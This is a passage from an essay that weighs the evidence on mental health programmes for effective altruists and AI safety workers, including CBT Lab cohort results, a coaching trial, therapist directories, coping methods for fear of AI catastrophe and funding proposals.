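|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.7 | 6.8 | −1.8 | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.9 | 7.3 | −1.2 | 81% |
| 2025 | 8.6 | 6.2 | −2.1 | 90% |

The typical participant started just below the depression threshold and ended well below it. The fall in depression was statistically significant every year, but the fall in anxiety was significant only in 2025, when the cohort was much larger than in either earlier year. Combined scores for mental health problems improved by roughly half a standard deviation, productivity by slightly less, and positive mental health by slightly more.

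Three of 42 people dropped out of the 2023 pilot. In 2024, eight of 59 dropped out of the standard groups and another three skipped the final survey. People who leave a course are probably less satisfied with it than those who stay, but too few left for their absence to explain the whole improvement.

### Why people might have improved anyway

None of these cohorts had an untreated group for comparison. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three months later whatever they did. Suppose a woman's depression score drifts between 5 and 11 and averages 8, and she applies in a bad month, when it is 11. Twelve weeks later, her expected score is about 8 even without treatment. That three-point fall is larger than the average fall in any CBT Lab cohort.

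Applicants wait some weeks for the course to begin, so part of this recovery would happen before the first survey. During the course, participants may also find jobs, winter may end, and those who have spent fifty hours on the course and like their facilitator may rate themselves a little more generously. A comparison group would share the effects of new jobs and the change of season, but not this reason for more generous ratings.

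In late 2023 Rethink Wellbeing acknowledged that time alone could explain the pilot's results and planned a randomised trial for 2024. It then registered a different kind of study. In *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, participants would choose between versions of the course, and everyone would get one. In its latest advertisement, the organisation still calls this a "controlled clinical trial" and also says that it had no untreated control group.

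Kuhlmeier and colleagues compared the standard groups with a three-session version and with one that taught Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts with different aims. They found no reliable differences in the results, although people in the three-session version attended only 51% of their sessions. The extra sessions may add little, or most people might have improved without any course. The comparison was also too small to show that the versions work equally well, since it appears to include final answers from only about 95 of the 137 participants.

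A randomised trial would have been feasible. More than 350 people applied to the 2023 programme, which served 42. Rethink Wellbeing could have drawn lots among suitable applicants and surveyed those who missed out before offering them a later place. About 64 people in each group would be enough to detect a benefit of half a standard deviation, while detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 in each group.

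Randomised trials have found that similar CBT courses led by lay people work, so there is good reason to expect some benefit. But Akin's proposal to universities, *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*, goes further and likens the improvements to those from individual therapy. The therapist Hannah Boettcher told 80,000 Hours that therapy beats no treatment by about 0.8 standard deviations. That figure excludes any improvement people make without treatment, whereas the CBT Lab's half a standard deviation includes it.

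### The claim of eight extra hours

Rethink Wellbeing has given three estimates of the gain in productivity: five to nine hours a week, about eight, and most recently four to eight. Its *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains the estimate of eight hours, which is for the 2024 cohort. Participants reported working 2.7 hours more each week than before. They also reported that mental health problems impaired their work less, by about 19 percentage points, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours a week.

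The 5.2 hours were not measured directly but calculated from a questionnaire that asks people to rate how much their problems affected their work, from 0 to 10. If someone working 27 hours a week lowers her answer from 5 to 3, the method counts this as a gain of 20% of 27 hours, or 5.4 hours. She may well be getting more done, but the lower rating could also reflect a better mood.

The 27 hours is surprisingly low for a group of ambitious altruists. In the pilot, average working time rose from 23 to 28 hours a week. Many participants were students, and others may have been too depressed or distracted to work full time, so for them an extra five hours could be a recovery. For someone who can't stop working, success might mean working five hours less, which would appear as a loss on this measure.

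Missing data make only a modest difference to the average gain, which falls from 7.9 hours a week to 6.4 if the 11 people without final results in 2024 gained nothing. The course's estimated value depends far more on how much of the gain it caused and how long that gain lasts. Rethink Wellbeing values a gain of eight hours a week at $8,900–$12,100 a year, about twenty times the cost of a place, but this assumes that a gain measured at week 12 lasts a full year.

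The course also takes about 54 hours of a participant's time. If it caused all eight of her extra hours a week, she would make up that time in about seven weeks. If it caused only two of them, she would need 27 weeks. Feeling less miserable is still a benefit, even if she never makes up the hours.

A reader of the pilot results worried that advertising productivity gains to people who already feel guilty about their productivity might make them feel pressure to show an increase. Sam Bernecker, who managed the programme, replied that the promise of productivity attracts people who don't think they deserve help for their own sake, and that the sessions give people a chance to question the belief that they must be productive to be worthy. This seems a reasonable compromise, but participants who joined to gain productive hours may be inclined to report gaining them.

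### A randomised trial of coaching

*RCT results* describes a trial by Overcome, an organisation that trains volunteer coaches. The trial enrolled 117 people from 25 countries who were in the worst quarter of adults for procrastination, about a third of them recruited through the EA Forum. Participants either had four weekly coaching sessions or waited four weeks before getting the same sessions. The coaches helped them find what triggered their procrastination, plan around it, and question the thoughts that kept it going.

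The coached group improved by about 1.5 standard deviations more than the waiting-list group, which means a randomly chosen coached person would do better than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list about 86% of the time. The coached group's life satisfaction also rose more. Twenty of the 114 people in the analysis had missing answers, but excluding those people hardly changed the result.

Comparison with a waiting list could make coaching look better than it is, because people on the list know that help is coming and procrastinators may be especially likely to leave the problem until it arrives. The trial also can't show how long the benefit lasts, because the waiting group began its own coaching after four weeks. A month after finishing, coached people had improved slightly further. One participant reported still procrastinating considerably less than before, "although the relapse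 is real".

Overcome reported on its own programme, so an independent replication would be useful. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement, has since funded 200 free places. Procrastination is a very different problem from fear of extinction, but the trial shows that a small organisation can run a randomised test among effective altruists.

### Therapists and the Mental Health Navigator

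Some therapists work mainly with effective altruists. *Resources On Mental Health And Finding A Therapist* named two in 2021, Ewelina Tur and Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi. Nobody has compared their results with those of other therapists. Boettcher says the type of therapy predicts results less well than whether clients trust their therapist, feel understood and expect the therapy to help. Knowledge of the community may help with all three, but a therapist without it could still get better results by being warmer.

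The Mental Health Navigator, which began in October 2019, lists therapists, coaches and psychiatrists whom community members recommend. Users can read reviews and sort providers by cost, location and availability. The reviews are useful for finding a provider, but they are a poor measure of how well therapy works, because the people who recommend a therapist are mostly those whom therapy helped.

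The Navigator's volunteers also met people individually, listened, and directed them to suitable help. This service opened to everyone in September 2023 and closed early the next year (Mental Health Navigator, 2025). Most volunteers had moved to new jobs, training each replacement cost £400–500, and the remaining organiser couldn't run it alone. In 2025 the charity widened its list of free and cheap resources to serve people outside effective altruism, and Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism took over the separate list of providers for effective altruists. Users could fill in a feedback form after meeting a volunteer, but the charity never tested whether they recovered faster than people who looked for help on their own.

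### Spare capacity and unmet need

Outside conferences, one coach with ten years in the movement has received only about a dozen enquiries from it in almost five years, and has taken on fewer than half of the people who enquired. The coach noted that the Navigator lists 80 providers and an online channel for coaches and therapists has 122 members. Yet in a 2023 survey by Rethink Wellbeing and its partners, 74% of respondents said their need for mental health support was unmet or only partly met.

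Price probably explains much of this. Therapy or coaching typically costs $100–200 an hour, so twenty sessions cost $2,000–4,000. Only 30% of participants in the CBT Lab pilot were willing and able to pay even part of its much lower cost. Format matters too, since more than 60% in the survey preferred peer groups. Many people may want help that is free, sociable and led by someone else, a combination that private coaches don't offer.

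Spare capacity among coaches also doesn't help someone who needs a psychiatrist, or a therapist licensed in their country. Even people who can pay may not find a good match. One person who wrote a forum essay on anxiety in AI safety had looked for a therapist and found the existing lists not very helpful. *knowing too much alone* argues that the shortage is of people who can listen to this kind of distress without dismissing it or making it worse. If so, continuing to urge people to seek help would only send more of them to listeners who can't help.

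The 74% may also overstate the need, because people with unmet needs have more reason to answer such a survey. In February, Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre (*How Are EAs Really Doing?*, 2026) launched a new survey to help decide which programmes to build. Asking people what they last searched for, what they would pay and why they gave up would explain more than asking whether they need support.

### When the client has reason to be afraid

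In a standard CBT exercise, clients weigh the evidence for a fear. This tends to backfire with clients who have already spent years doing so. If they feel misunderstood, as Ivanov's client Bella did, they may also lose trust in their therapist, and Boettcher considers that trust most important.

The exercise can still help with her other thoughts. Even if she is right about AI, she may be wrong to think that her colleagues consider her a fraud or that taking Sunday off makes her a bad person. The exercise can also help someone who is certain that everyone will die, because nobody has enough evidence to be certain of that.

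On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg suggested acceptance as a way to handle the fear itself. He gave the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but might survive with treatment. If she insists that she'll be fine, she may skip the treatment, and the thought of death will keep returning anyway. Accepting that she may die lets her stop fighting the thought and put her effort into the treatment. A researcher can likewise accept that AI may kill everyone and keep trying to prevent it.

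Some clients resist feeling calmer because they think the danger justifies their fear. The psychiatrist David Burns asks such people to imagine a dial that controls the emotion and to choose a setting. When Greenberg tried this with Rodriguez, she said she would turn her fear down a long way, but not to zero. The exercise lets people keep as much fear as they find useful without having to agree that the danger is small.

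Greenberg limits his own general news to a service that sends him one story a day. For people who need to follow AI, he recommends choosing a few reliable sources and ignoring the rest. Once people trust those sources to catch anything important, they can stop checking for news in between. For example, a researcher might read one newsletter at nine each morning and ask a colleague to phone if something urgent happens.

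When people plan their rest, they often replace scrolling with something productive, such as an online course, and end up just as tired. Greenberg suggests choosing an activity that meets the same need as scrolling and that they will be glad of afterwards, such as a walk or a call to a friend. Boettcher adds that someone who spends all their spare energy on work always has little left, so the next bad week can lead to a long absence. She admits that she is tempted to use all her capacity and has to remind herself that it goes badly whenever she tries.

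For hopelessness, Greenberg recommends behavioural activation, one of the most effective treatments for depression. Depressed people stop doing things they used to enjoy, which makes them feel worse. In this treatment, they write down how much they expect to enjoy an activity, such as seeing a friend, then do it and record how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy it more than they expected. They can start the treatment without first deciding whether humanity will survive.

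In exposure therapy, people face what they fear until it frightens them less. It needs some care here, because compulsively checking the news keeps the fear going. Leaving the phone in another room is closer to real exposure, since the person has to put up with not knowing.

Trials of these methods have mostly involved people with ordinary anxiety or depression, and none seems to have involved people who fear an AI catastrophe. Using the methods for this group therefore relies on the reasonable guess that fear works in much the same way whether or not the danger is real.

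### The case for spending more

The August 2026 forum essay on anxiety called for more of nearly every kind of support, including a vetted network of therapists, peer groups for AI safety, better benefits, and training for managers. It suggested that the field should be willing to pay at least millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, to reduce the output it loses to mental health problems by one percentage point.

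The lower figure is plausible. If 3,000 people work in the field and each costs $150,000 a year, one per cent of their work costs $4.5 million a year. But the estimate that the field loses 6–7% of its output came from an AI model, and the writer had only skimmed the model's report. Rethink Wellbeing had earlier estimated a similar loss of 5–10% for effective altruism. It assumed that 10–30% of people have poor mental health and that each of them loses 35% of their productivity, a figure from research on people with depression. Multiplying these percentages gives 3.5–10.5%. Neither estimate is based on measurements of anyone's work in AI safety, so they can't confirm each other.

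The size of the loss also doesn't show how much of it funding could recover. Cutting a 6.5% loss by one percentage point means removing about 15% of it. A programme that removed a third of each participant's loss would have to reach almost half of everyone affected to achieve that. The CBT Lab has reached just over 230 people across all of effective altruism since 2023. A funder would do better to pay for a randomised trial first, then expand whichever programme gives the most relief for its cost.

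The urgency that distresses people also motivates them, so a treatment that relieved distress by making AI seem less important might reduce the work they do overall. The CBT Lab's results give little sign of this. In 2024, one in five participants said they felt more committed to effective altruism afterwards, and none said they felt less committed. However, people who had dropped out weren't asked, and some of those who were may have been reluctant to tell a charity from the movement that they had become less committed to it.

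### Treating people or changing their surroundings

More commitment isn't always a good result. A comment under 80,000 Hours' interview with Boettcher quotes an anonymous survey answer from a person who left a job working with children because effective altruists had convinced them they were needed. The person wrote that they became unproductive and unhappy for years, and were worse at their old job when they tried to return to it. They said they would give about a third of their net worth to undo their involvement.

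A CBT course might ease this person's shame, but it can't restore their career. They wanted organisers to stop telling people they were needed, to present the case for staying in an ordinary job, and to let newcomers try a project before giving anything up. These changes would cost little and reach people before they became ill. They would also lead fewer people to change careers, and the movement's organisations count career changes as successes. *EA is bad for mental health* argues that support alone can't fix the problem, because some of the movement's ideas are incompatible with basic principles of mental health.

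Wise (2019), in *Reducing imposter syndrome in interns and new staff*, recommends smaller changes that managers can make: telling each intern which strengths got them chosen, explaining what the manager expects, and giving regular feedback. She also suggests asking senior staff not to show off and helping people get to know each other outside their roles. Regular feedback leaves interns less room to imagine that they are failing, but nobody has tested Wise's advice, which she based on conversations with interns and managers.

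Therapy and changes to working conditions help different people. If a manager messages a team of twelve at midnight, three of them might see a therapist and learn to ignore the phone, while the other nine keep answering. If the manager stops, all twelve can sleep. A therapist can do more for someone who would lie awake anyway, or whose depression began long before the job.

The essay proposed peer circles, informal groups of AI safety workers who meet regularly to support each other. A commenter from another safety-critical industry described a similar group that formed by accident when people with the same job at competing companies met to work through shared technical problems. The meetings made the commenter feel less alone with those problems. A LessWrong commenter warned against relying on the same people as colleagues, friends and mental health support group, which is a real danger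 given what happened at Leverage. A circle would be safer if its members came from different employers and had no say over each other's jobs or grants.

Randomised trials can also test changes in management. A funder could offer manager training to forty organisations, draw lots for which twenty go first, and survey staff at all forty before the other twenty begin. The survey would have to include people who never ask for help, because therapy and peer groups miss them.
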